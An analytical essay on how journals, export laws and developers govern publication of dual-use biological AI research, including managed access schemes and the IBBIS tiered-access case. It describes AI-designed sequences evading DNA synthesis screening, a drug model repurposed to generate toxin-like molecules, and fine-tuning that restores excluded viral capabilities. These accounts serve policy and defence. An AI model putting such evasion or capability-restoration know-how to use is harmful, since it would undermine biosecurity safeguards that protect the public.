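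The United Kingdom has similar controls, but a separate statute protects scientific communication. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use export orders to regulate the communication of information in the ordinary course of research, or its release to the public, unless the interference is necessary. Ministers might still be able to use this exception to restrict publication in a serious case.

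Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for most work with human pathogens and toxins, whoever funds it, which closes a gap in the US approach. But the licence covers possession and use of biological material, not publication. The licensing scheme was already in force when Evans's team made horsepox virus in Alberta, and it left journals to decide whether to publish the paper.

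China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier kinds. It also requires anyone who gives foreign organisations access to information on China's human genetic resources to notify the government first and submit a copy. This rule would apply to a Chinese author who posted human genomes alongside a paper, but not to one who posted virus sequences. China's separate Export Control Law covers technical data about controlled items.

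| Rules | A paper | A dataset | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | Only through duties on authors and institutions | Only through the same duties | Purely computational work is not prohibited unless an entity of concern is involved |
| US export control | Exempt if published or submitted for open publication | Same exemption | Exempt if the developer publishes it |
| EU export control | Possibly, before publication; basic research is exempt | Possibly, on the same terms | Only if it counts as controlled software or technology |
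| UK export control | As in the EU, with extra protection for scientific communication | As for a paper | As in the EU |
| Canada's pathogen law | No | No | No |
| China's Biosecurity Law | No direct rule on papers | Yes, for human genetic information going abroad | No specific rule |

Under most of these systems, a file is easiest to control before it is published. Open release, which worries biosecurity specialists most, often takes a file outside the rules. Export officials have a sensible reason for this, since requiring a licence for something anyone can download achieves nothing. But it means a company selling its model to one foreign laboratory may need a licence, while a team that gives the same model to everyone may not.

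### When an author has no policy to follow

An editor can't assume somebody else has already reviewed a paper for misuse. If the antibody team works in a country with no dual-use policy, it could truthfully answer Springer's question about regulatory status and PLOS's question about DURC without telling the editor anything about the model.

US authors were in a similar position after May 2025, and the July 2026 policy has not fully solved the problem. The government has replaced the policy that defined DURC, but journals still use the term on their forms. An author could now truthfully say that no federal policy classes their work as DURC, even if the work would need review as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Journals could avoid this by describing the possible harm in plain words and asking whether anyone has assessed it.

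The NIH notice pauses research activities but does not mention manuscripts about work the team has already finished. A pause means that somebody thought the project might fit a broad definition, and the agency may have flagged an experiment that the manuscript doesn't describe. An editor who learns of a pause therefore has a good reason to ask questions but a poor reason to reject the paper.

Without a national rule, the journal has to apply its own standard, perhaps with help from WHO's voluntary guidance. The safest course is to ask every author the same questions. If the journal relied on national approval instead, authors from strictly regulated countries would face two reviews and others might face none.

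### Should publishers have legal duties?

The best argument for a law is that it could cover every journal in a country, so authors could not take a rejected paper to a less careful one. A law could also cover privately funded work, which grant conditions mostly miss. Editors might welcome some of this, because a legal duty would give them an answer to authors who complain about delay, and legislators could also require the government to provide security advice promptly.

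The main difficulty is defining what editors would have to stop. The 2003 signatories could not define dangerous information, and the 2026 definition depends on whether research "could" have serious consequences. A funding agency can work with vague wording because it can question applicants and change experiments before they start. An editor who could be fined for missing a dangerous paper, but faced no penalty for rejecting a harmless one, would have a strong incentive to reject doubtful papers. Ordinary research on vaccines and drug resistance would suffer most, because much of it resembles work that could lead to the outcomes listed in the definition.

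A national law would also apply only within its own country. Authors could submit to a foreign journal or post the work online, where it might get less scrutiny. In the United States, a duty to reject certain papers would face the same constitutional objection as a court order. Nobody has shown that journal review prevents misuse, so legislators would have little evidence of a benefit to weigh against these drawbacks.

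A narrower law could require journals to have a review procedure and keep records of its use, while leaving each decision to the editor. This would be easier to defend in court and less likely to suppress useful work. The records would also give researchers figures they now lack on flagged and modified papers. The law would not stop a determined author from finding a willing journal, and a small society journal might struggle to pay for expert advice. Still, the objections are mostly about cost, whereas a duty to reject dangerous papers would require a definition of "dangerous" that nobody has yet written.

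## Do rules written for laboratory work fit computational biology?

Rules written for laboratory work fit a computational study of a known pathogen fairly well, but they fit a general-purpose tool badly, because someone could apply the tool to almost any protein and its developers may never have thought about pathogens.

The fullest discussion of this problem took place at the National Academies' workshop of 3 and 4 April 2025. The US National Science Foundation sponsored the event, and 250 people from government, industry, universities, non-profits and scientific publishing took part. The proceedings record the views of individuals, not a consensus, whereas the Fink report gave the advice of a committee. When the proceedings attribute an opinion to "many participants", readers can tell that it was common, but not how many people disagreed.

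Participants started from the US policy of May 2024, which has since been rescinded. Their criticisms still apply to journals, because checks such as the American Society for Microbiology's eight questions work much like that policy.

### Tools with no stated harmful use

A list of pathogens covers a paper only if the paper involves one of them, and a list of experiments covers it only if somebody has done or plans to do one of them. A model trained on proteins from thousands of species may match neither list, even if it would work well on a dangerous virus.

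The proceedings compare such tools to a 3D printer, which can make a gun although it isn't intended to. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, described a case from chemistry. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues took an AI model they had built to find medicines and used it to design molecules resembling known toxins, including a chemical weapon. Ekins had no training in dual-use issues and did not assess the risks and benefits. He also owned the company, so nobody else oversaw the work. According to the National Academies, an article about the exercise went online by mistake and stayed freely available for a month. People later contacted Ekins hoping to use the technology for harm, and he refused.

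Even an honest statement of a model's purpose can go out of date. One participant mentioned the structure predictor AlphaFold, which other researchers have since learned to run in reverse to design proteins, starting with the function they want and working back to a sequence. Editors will therefore learn more by asking authors what else their model could do than by asking what it is for.

According to Walsh and Gronvall, few AI tools produce the kind of result that the older rules were meant to catch. One of the few can predict which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, about as accurately as some laboratory methods. Many more tools come from work unrelated to pathogens. Somebody could in theory misuse them, but it is often unclear how well they would work for that purpose.

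A rule that covered only AI would leave a different gap, because it would miss older methods. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that methods that compare related sequences to find the parts evolution has preserved can still match AI on some tasks, such as predicting a virus's traits.

### Harmless parts that become risky together

Most participants regarded aggregation as a significant risk, because several datasets, models or findings that are each harmless alone could together give someone a dangerous capability. One participant suggested that if an earlier study showed how to get from A to B, and a new manuscript shows how to get from B to C, the journal should ask whether going from A to C would be dangerous.

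An editor would find this test hard to apply. The first study might be in another field, or exist only as code in a repository. There are also more possible combinations than any reviewer could check. If 1,000 earlier results could be relevant, a new result forms 1,000 pairs with them and 499,500 groups of three. The editor therefore depends on an expert happening to think of the right combination.

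The test also treats authors unequally, because only the second team can still have its paper refused, even though its work may be no riskier than the first team's. If many teams each take a small step, every paper may pass even though the series would not have passed as a whole, a problem one participant compared to a frog in a slowly heating kettle.

Some participants pointed out that information can be low-risk only because it is obscure, and that AI systems can now find and combine scattered material. An editor who asks only whether a paper contains anything new, as the horsepox committee did, would miss this danger.

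A journal could reasonably ask reviewers whether a manuscript supplies the missing step in something dangerous they already know about. The question would take a few minutes to answer and would catch obvious cases but not surprising ones.

### How easily could someone make it?

No accepted method exists for judging how easily someone could turn a design into a physical product. Participants saw this as a significant gap, because a design that nobody can build is much less worrying than one a competent student could build in a week.

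Nobody can safely build a dangerous design to test it, so developers can instead use a proxy, a harmless task that requires a similar ability. EvolutionaryScale tests its protein models this way. A good result on a proxy shows that a model is capable in general, but people still have to guess whether the ability carries over to pathogens. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run the risky experiments under strict controls.

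Participants also differed over how much certainty they needed. One thought a 50 percent chance that a set of candidate designs included something highly concerning was enough to justify precautions. Laboratory proof will rarely be available for the worst designs, because nobody should make them, but acting on predictions alone will restrict some models that would never have worked.

### The seven criteria

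Participants split into groups to discuss how to assess the benefits and risks of sharing computational work. The National Academies sorted their suggestions into seven areas:

- **Societal benefit:** for example, the value for vaccines or diagnostic tests, and for underserved populations
- **Predictive power and scope:** how accurate the model is, and how many species or systems it covers
- **Technical capability and design potential:** whether it could help give a pathogen dangerous properties
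- **Accessibility and ease of use:** how much skill and equipment a user needs
- **Oversight, provenance and access control:** whether anyone can trace where the model came from, who uses it and for what
- **Potential for misuse and malicious intent:** whether it fits known ways of causing mass harm, and how cheaply
- **Disproportionate impacts:** whether some groups of people would face more of the risk

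Only the third area closely resembles the older lists of experiments. The second can count for or against release, because accuracy makes a model more useful to everyone, including an attacker. The proceedings don't weight the areas or set a passing threshold, so two editors could agree on every answer and still reach different decisions.

### One model, three sets of rules

Suppose a university team wants stain-removing enzymes for laundry detergent that keep working in a hot wash. The team trains a general protein model on public sequences from all kinds of organisms. The model predicts which changes would make any given protein more stable. The team tests the model on a dozen detergent enzymes, writes a paper and posts the weights for anyone to download.

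The first check is whether the paper includes a listed agent. The 2012 US policy covered 15 agents and toxins that officials thought posed "the greatest risks of deliberate misuse", as FAS (2012) reported. None of them appears in the paper, so it passes this check.

The second check uses a list of experiments. Greater stability is on the American Society for Microbiology's checklist, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that it is also among the outcomes in the July 2026 US policy. But the checklist covers pathogens, and the policy applies only to biological agents and to research that could seriously harm society. The team has stabilised an ingredient of washing powder, so the paper passes this check too.

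The seven criteria give a less tidy result:

| Check | What an editor would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent list | No listed pathogen or toxin | Pass |
| Experiment list | More stable enzymes, no altered pathogen | Pass |
| Societal benefit | Better detergent, and a useful tool for other protein engineers | Favours release |
| Predictive power and scope | Accurate on a dozen enzymes, but untested on the many other proteins it accepts | Unclear |
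| Technical capability | No harmful purpose, but nobody has checked how it performs on proteins from pathogens | Unclear |
| Ease of use | Free to download and simple to run | Raises concern |
| Access control | Nobody can trace or recall the copies | Raises concern |
| Potential for misuse | No obvious route to mass harm | Favours release |
| Disproportionate impacts | None apparent | Favours release |

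The journal should almost certainly publish this paper, and both lists lead to that decision faster. But a model with the same description that was far better at handling viral proteins would also pass, because neither list covers performance. The seven criteria at least help the editor see that the paper lacks a test of the model on proteins that matter for safety.

The two concerns in the table are less helpful because they would apply to nearly every model with open weights. An editor who delayed a paper for these concerns alone would have to delay most papers in the field. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos proposed a shorter set of questions, asking whether the research enables harmful capabilities, whether someone without specialist knowledge could easily exploit or enhance the model, and whether it could inform or inspire a malicious actor. These questions have a similar weakness, because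 a cautious editor could answer "possibly" to all three about the detergent model.

Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the workshop, said that editors usually consult several experts about borderline papers. She added that journals "don't really have a good general solution".

### Capabilities instead of lists

Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure what a biological AI model can do, whichever pathogens it was trained on. They acknowledge that lists of pathogens give people clear rules and remain useful for controlling access to the organisms themselves. But a list cannot cover a new threat in advance, and it may make people less watchful for one.

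To decide which capabilities matter, they took the research outcomes that worried the authors of the 2024 US policy and gave examples of AI capabilities that correspond to each. In broad terms, the examples cover designing or predicting changes to:

- how a pathogen spreads, and which hosts it can infect
- how much harm a pathogen or toxin does, and to whom
- how long it survives in the environment
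- how well it resists immunity, treatment or detection

They also included some methods for producing large training datasets, and AI systems that would help with laboratory work or with getting around controls on materials. The only example they considered fully demonstrated was about evading immunity. The antibody model belongs in the same category, so this approach would flag it for testing even though it might pass the microbiology society's checklist.

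Pannu and colleagues would prioritize capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread between people can kill many, but a contagious pathogen can keep spreading beyond the people first exposed. However, Lynda Stuart told the workshop that designing toxins was perhaps more feasible than designing viruses, though still difficult. Evaluators who prioritize pandemics might therefore look first at the threat that may be harder to create.

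The approach also depends on tests that barely existed when they wrote. In spring 2025, they knew of no published external biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. They described their own categories as generic and asked governments and developers to turn them into standard tests. Developers would decide in advance which results would trigger which precautions, then run the tests before releasing a model. A journal couldn't run such tests itself, but it could ask for the results, and a low score would help the detergent team.

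Laboratory research also has few clear criteria. Within weeks of the July 2026 US policy, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Can computation alone harm anyone?

Many scientists doubt that computational work needs its own rules. They argue that a digital design cannot infect anyone, and that a person who wanted to use a dangerous one would still have to make it, at which point laboratory rules and DNA screening apply. They also argue that broad rules would slow down thousands of harmless projects.

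Walsh and Gronvall interviewed virologists about these views between May and July 2024. They approached 84 people, mostly academics who had published on virology policy, and 21 agreed to talk. They excluded one interview because the interviewee, an epidemiologist, had little hands-on experience with viruses. Nineteen of the remaining 20 interviewees were academic virologists. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes and followed prepared questions, though people could depart from them. The study did not attribute remarks to individuals.

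Almost nobody thought any set of experiments should be off-limits on a computer. Some reasoned that the real risk comes from laboratory work, which already has safety rules. Others added conditions, and a few said that people working on certain pathogens should expect no privacy, or that some computational experiments made sense only where access was restricted.

The interviewees were also sceptical about what AI could do. Several asked why it would be better than nature at making pathogens more harmful, when scientists cannot routinely do this. Others couldn't see why someone planning an attack would bother with AI, since deadly biological agents already exist. Most said they would need laboratory data to believe that a model could design a novel pathogen, and none suggested that computer results would be enough. They complained that "novel pathogen", a phrase close to the wording of the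 2024 policy, had no clear meaning. It could describe a slightly different COVID-19 variant or something with a function nobody had seen before.

Their worry about broad rules came partly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many felt that politicised fear had led to calls for excessive restrictions on their work. They wanted virologists to help write any new policy instead of commenting on a finished draft. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the study, said at the workshop that scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows because research on it has been so difficult.

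The study is good evidence of what some informed people worried about, but weaker evidence of the risk itself. Three-quarters of those approached did not take part, nearly all the interviewees were American academics, and most did not routinely use AI in their research. Few knew much about the policy debate, and many expected to change their minds as the technology improved. Walsh and Gronvall concluded that officials should first work out how to assess risks and benefits, and leave specific restrictions until later.

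#### Replies to the objection

Supporters of some control accept that harm requires a physical step, but they argue that a journal has to act before that step because open release is permanent. This argument alone would justify withholding almost anything, so it is persuasive only when the released file could plausibly lead to serious harm.

Accuracy may also matter less than the sceptics assume. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center pointed out that a design tool can be useful without being right every time. Stuart agreed and thought that filtering candidates well mattered more, because it reduces the laboratory work. Since the interviews, researchers have also produced laboratory evidence of the general kind the virologists wanted, though for viruses that infect only bacteria. Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*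 reports that 16 AI-designed viruses worked when a team made and tested them.

A more direct answer to the complaint about broad rules is to write narrow ones. In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities proposed in *Science* that governments limit public access to a small set of new and sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. More than 100 researchers supported the idea, Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported. The proposal would not affect the detergent team, whose sequences were already public and mostly unrelated to pathogens. But somebody would have to decide which data to restrict, and Jassi Pannu, one of the paper's authors, acknowledged that no framework with expert backing yet identifies the risky datasets.

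The objection is therefore a good argument against rules for all of computational biology, but a weaker one against a rule for models that have shown a dangerous capability in testing. The US government mostly sided with the objectors in its July 2026 policy.

### What journals' "AI policies" cover

Journals' AI policies usually cover the use of AI to write or review papers. Kirby, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, checked the instructions for authors at 100 leading neurology journals, with data up to July 2025. Of these, 97 had an AI policy. All 97 barred naming AI tools as authors, and 96 required authors to disclose AI use. Policies varied more on images, with 37 journals allowing AI-generated ones and 39 forbidding them.

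Kirby and colleagues' audit of neurology journals shows how quickly journals can adopt similar policies when a problem affects every author. Dual-use policies were much rarer in Hurst and Bobier's audit. Kirby and colleagues did not look for rules on misuse, and neurology journals seldom handle papers on pathogens, so their audit can't show that such rules are missing.

The word "risk" in Springer Nature's rules can be misleading. Its August 2026 summary, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), sets out a "risk-assessment framework" with green, amber and red levels. Polishing a paper's language is green, asking an AI tool to recommend a statistical test is amber, and fabricating data or delegating peer review to a language model is red. The framework covers risks to human judgement, accountability and confidentiality, so a team could stay at green throughout while releasing a model with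 a dangerous capability. Only Springer Nature's separate dual-use policy would apply to that model.

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* have stricter rules for reviewing. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, November 2026) requires authors to include a statement on their use of AI and bars reviewers and editors from using AI to assess a manuscript. The ban extends to models that run privately on a reviewer's own computer. Jackson and colleagues wanted to keep manuscripts confidential and to get the reviewer's own expert opinion. The article does not discuss whether the science in a paper could be misused.

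Such a ban may unintentionally weaken security. Software that searches the literature might be the only practical way to check a manuscript against hundreds of thousands of possible combinations with earlier work. Springer Nature leaves some room for such searches by letting reviewers use AI for support if they keep manuscripts out of unsecured or public tools. An editor at the *JCI* journals who wanted to run one would first need to change the policy.

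## Can a paper be published without releasing everything?

An editor worried about one file or passage can often publish the rest of the paper. Journals and developers have several ways to do this, and the table shows how each would apply to the antibody model.

| Option | What the antibody team would do | How the protection could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold the paper back while vaccine developers use the predictions | Another team publishes similar work |
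| Redaction | Report how accurate the model is but leave out its predictions | A knowledgeable reader works out the missing part |
| Managed access | Give the weights only to applicants whose identity and purpose somebody has checked | An approved user passes on a copy |
| Hosted service | Keep the weights on its own server and let users send in queries | Someone steals the weights or lies to get an account |
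| Leaving out data | Train a public version without the most sensitive virus sequences | Someone trains the model further on the missing data |

A team can combine redaction with managed access, and needs to if other scientists are to use the missing part. The attempt to redact the H5N1 papers failed largely because nobody had built a system for managed access. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper that came with one.

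### How Wittmann and colleagues got their paper published

*The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) summarises the paper's finding that AI-designed sequences could get past the software DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. The team and several companies have since reduced this weakness.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft came across the weakness in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, brought their write-up to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

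They followed a custom from cybersecurity, in which people who discover a flaw first tell those who can fix it and publish once a fix is available. They therefore had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's feature article *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already so close to the problem that there was no point in excluding them.

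The confidential work lasted ten months, according to Horvitz's account for Microsoft, *When AI Meets Biology*. But Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two, after which the team tested whether it worked beyond the original case. In July 2024 the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the new software still missed a small fraction of the sequences.

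Deciding what to publish took longer than fixing the software. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were so bad that scientists should never share such information.

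James Diggans, a co-author, was referring to this process when he told the National Academies' workshop that the most cautious reviewers had the most influence. He wanted formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard, so that people "don't talk past each other". The team posted a preprint in December 2024 that omitted much of the detail.

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gave a milder account on the podcast, saying that the reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. Both accounts could be true, since reviewers who find a paper too vague usually explain what is missing. Horvitz told The Tech he wasn't surprised, because the team wanted to prevent others from replicating the designs.

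The team then proposed to keep the most sensitive material out of the paper but let approved researchers request it indefinitely, and *Science* accepted. Tessa Alexanian, another author, said the published version restored a lot of information missing from the preprint. The access scheme therefore seems to have let the team publish more than it otherwise would have, because the same document no longer had to satisfy both the most cautious adviser and the most demanding reviewer.

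### The arrangement with IBBIS

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where Alexanian is a technical lead, holds the restricted material. The authors decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would help an attacker who could already use the public tools. They published the items that would help very little. Alexanian told the podcast that this comparison let them release more than they would have by asking only whether an item was sensitive.

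They sorted what remained into three tiers. The first contains the designed sequences, the second adds the record of which sequences the screening software caught, and the third contains the code. They thought each tier could save an attacker some work, and that the later tiers could save more, but they did not claim that any of them would make an attack easy.

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the files.

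Alexanian said the authors designed the process around reasons for refusing people, assuming that most applicants should get in. Applicants with no recognisable institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it is wrong. The authors borrowed much of this from DNA synthesis companies, which already check their customers.

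Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently. It also planned for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, and for the material to be declassified when the risk subsides. Horvitz's account gives no date for declassification and no test for whether the risk has fallen far enough. Without either, the committee could leave material restricted for decades because nobody had asked it to look again.

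There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long they waited. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether approval is the norm, as the authors intended. IBBIS could publish these figures without revealing anything hazardous, and they would be the first real evidence of how such a scheme works for a journal article.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because the organisation that runs it is not independent of the paper. A scientist who suspects a mistake in the restricted data must request it from an organisation that employs one of the authors and received its endowment from the employer of two others. An expert committee and written reasons for refusal make abuse less likely, and nobody has reported any. A journal copying the scheme could choose a steward with no connection to the paper.

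Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The editors he thanked included Valda Vinson, who had told the workshop six months earlier that journals had no good general solution for borderline papers.

Outside scientists mostly approved of the project. Arturo Casadevall told NPR that he viewed it favourably but wondered what weaknesses were still undiscovered. He also noted that the team had not made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. David Relman of Stanford University praised the work but said it left him wondering what people were supposed to do next.

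Diggans thought the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA might be very close to zero. In ten years, his company, Twist Bioscience, had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement. If he is right, the scheme may never turn away an attacker, and its value lies in protecting against a rare but very harmful event. But his figure comes from one company and leaves out any orders it failed to notice, which is the kind of order the paper was about.

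### When withholding is enough

Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues used a simpler kind of redaction for the chemistry exercise that Ekins described to the workshop. They published the exercise in 2022 to warn that a model for finding medicines could also propose poisons. The model had generated 40,000 candidate molecules. WBHM reports that the team did not openly publish the molecules' structures or make them in a laboratory, because they thought either step was far too dangerous.

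Leaving out the list of poisons did little damage to the paper's purpose. Urbina and colleagues wanted drug developers to realise that their own models could design such molecules, and developers can act on that warning without seeing the list. In the *Science* paper, the withheld sequences were useful to defenders too, because companies that write screening software need examples to test it on. Simple redaction would have warned these companies of the problem but left them unable to check their own products.

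An editor can ask who would need the withheld part to protect people. If nobody would, redaction takes much less work than a permanent access scheme. If a few dozen laboratories or companies would need it, redaction alone shifts part of the risk to the people they are trying to protect.

As with other redacted work, readers of the chemistry paper still have to take the authors' word for what they withheld. This is a bigger problem for a precise measurement that a government might use to write rules than for a claim that a model can produce worrying suggestions, which other chemists could believe from their own experience.

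### Sharing a model through a hosted service

Authors can also choose which parts of a biological AI model to release. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, considers what a recipient can do with each part. Code alone may be enough for a reviewer to judge whether the method is new. With both the code and the training data, a competent user who can afford the computing can build an equivalent model.

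Withholding a model's weights while releasing everything else works only if the model is expensive to train. The AI Security Institute's experiment with coding agents suggests that it may achieve very little for a small tool.

A developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an application programming interface (API), which accepts queries and returns results. Users never hold the weights, and the developer can watch for suspicious use, keep safeguards in place and close accounts. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest level openly. For the others, they would check users first but accept lighter checks for API access than for a full download.

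Companies already do something similar, partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's service, and people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offered its protein model ESM3 through an API and released a smaller version for academic research. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, restricts certain keywords and sequences on its platform. Scientists who need them can apply for access, and a review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*.

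A hosted service would suit the antibody model fairly well. A vaccine developer could submit a virus sequence and receive predictions, and the team could limit how many predictions each user received. Peer reviewers could also test the model on new examples, which is a better check than reading the reported results.

The reviewer still couldn't see how the model reached its answers or whether its training data overlapped with the test data, a common reason for inflated scores. If the team updated the model or ran out of money to run the service, later scientists couldn't repeat the work. A journal could reduce this problem by asking the team to deposit a frozen copy of the weights with a trusted steward, as Wittmann and colleagues did with their code.

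### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers restrict what a model learns so that they can release it more freely. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of ESM3's training data, including some from select agents, and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. Nick Sofroniew told the April 2025 workshop that the model stayed useful for most purposes but did worse on some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness (how well a virus reproduces and spreads). He acknowledged this reduced the model's value to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. He called the decision cautious and said the company would consider including such sequences in future models.

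The developers of Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (people, other animals, plants and fungi, among others) out of its training data. Many of the experts Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) asked for *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* doubted this method would work. Developers build these models to do well on things they have not seen before, so a model might infer a good deal about human viruses from the rest of its training data. A test with OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, gave this doubt some support. Its developers removed whole groups of protein shapes from the training data, and the model still predicted those shapes nearly as well. At the time, nobody had tested how Evo performed on the viruses its developers had excluded.

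Later work on its successor, Evo 2, suggests that the exclusion had an effect but was easy to undo. Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Anyone with the weights and the missing data can therefore restore much of the ability that the original model lacked.

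The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of model and different gaps in the training data. Protein folding follows rules that apply across all of life, so a model can learn them from harmless proteins. How a particular virus escapes human antibodies may depend more on traits specific to that group of viruses. Excluding data is likely to protect more when the dangerous ability depends on specialised data than when general biology is enough.

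Exclusion therefore works best together with some control over the weights or the data. Most viral sequences are already public, which is why some researchers want limits on a small set of new and especially sensitive data. Exclusion appeals to journals because authors can publish the weights and let anybody check the paper's claims about other organisms. But exclusion would be useless for the antibody team, whose model is designed to predict what a virus will do.

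### Who pays for restricted access?

Restricting data makes a result harder to check, even for scientists who are given access. A scientist who obtains the *Science* paper's withheld data can repeat the analysis, but has promised not to disclose the data. If she finds an error, she may be unable to publish the evidence, and readers will have to take her word for it. IBBIS could address this by helping critics publish a version that leaves out the hazardous details. Until then, restricted results are reproducible in a narrower sense than scientists usually mean, because only a selected group can repeat the analysis and everyone else has to rely on their conclusions.

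The choice of that group can also be unfair. Checks on identity and purpose are easier to pass for someone at a famous university, with an official email address and a supervisor who responds to inquiries, than for an independent researcher or a virologist at a small institute in a country the committee knows little about. That virologist may be closest to the next outbreak. Vinson suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of their two main principles and want criteria that legitimate users can meet in very different circumstances.

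Open release is also unfair, because a free download is little use to someone without the computers to run it. Rosetta Commons, a community of scientists who develop protein design software, reports in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2025) that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face brought the tools to researchers without computing expertise, and that hosted web servers reached more people by supplying the computing as well. A well-run hosted service with light checks could therefore serve a poor laboratory better than open weights would, but a slow one that demanded proof of institutional status would serve it worse.

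Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the workshop that managed access would be too expensive for independent academics and small start-ups, and that government funders would need to help. She also thought it would work only if journals and funders aligned their own rules with it. Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly.

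The *Science* paper doesn't show that ordinary authors could afford the same arrangement. Microsoft could pay for a permanent endowment and for senior staff to spend more than a year on the problem, while a university team's grant might end soon after it submits its paper. A second scheme should cost less, since the tiers, forms and agreements now exist. Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to other people about setting one up for their data.

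Approved users can also leak the material by sharing a file, losing a laptop or being hacked. A signed agreement lets the steward punish a leak but not reverse it. The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the material in a given year. The chance of at least one leak in five years is then about 10 percent with 20 users and about 63 percent with 200. A scheme that lets people download files therefore cannot admit many users and remain very secure. An API avoids part of this problem, because users receive only answers to their own queries and the developer has only one copy of the weights to protect.

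A leak is also less damaging if it comes late. If some of the *Science* paper's restricted sequences leaked now, an attacker would face screening software that its makers had already updated to better detect them.

### Can withholding be undone?

The main argument for withholding a file is that the journal can still publish it later if it turns out to be harmless, whereas nobody can collect the copies of a published file that turns out to be dangerous. Carter and Butchello make this point about models, since some version of an openly released model will probably always be available. When the risk is uncertain and people expect to learn more soon, waiting keeps both choices open.

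The reply is that releasing withheld material later does not undo the harm caused by the delay. If a paper would help people design a vaccine or repair a defence, those who fall ill before it appears do not benefit from it. Diggans, who helped keep the screening weakness secret for months, also warned the workshop that too much caution could hold up research that leads to countermeasures.

The disagreement depends partly on how long repairs take and how much defenders can benefit in the meantime. Suppose that publishing a result would save 10 lives a month, but publishing it immediately carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people. A six-month delay would allow repairs that remove this chance. On average, the delay would prevent 50 deaths from an attack but allow 60 deaths that publication would have prevented, so the journal should publish immediately. If the repairs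 took only three months, the delay would allow 30 deaths and would be worth it. A six-month delay would also be worth it if managed access gave defenders half the benefit in the meantime, because it would again allow only 30 deaths.

No editor has figures like these, but the example shows why people who agree about the facts can still disagree about publication. Someone who has a pandemic in mind might replace 50,000 deaths with 5 million, which would make even a long delay seem worthwhile. A sceptic will answer that the 1 in 1,000 is a guess. That objection is strongest when nobody can say how the harm would come about, and it loses force when a team has already demonstrated the vulnerability an attacker would use, as Wittmann and colleagues had.

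The example also suggests that delay is useful only if someone uses the time to fix the problem, as companies did when they rewrote their screening software. Without a fix under way, a delay mostly postpones the risk, and it protects less as other scientists make the same discovery.

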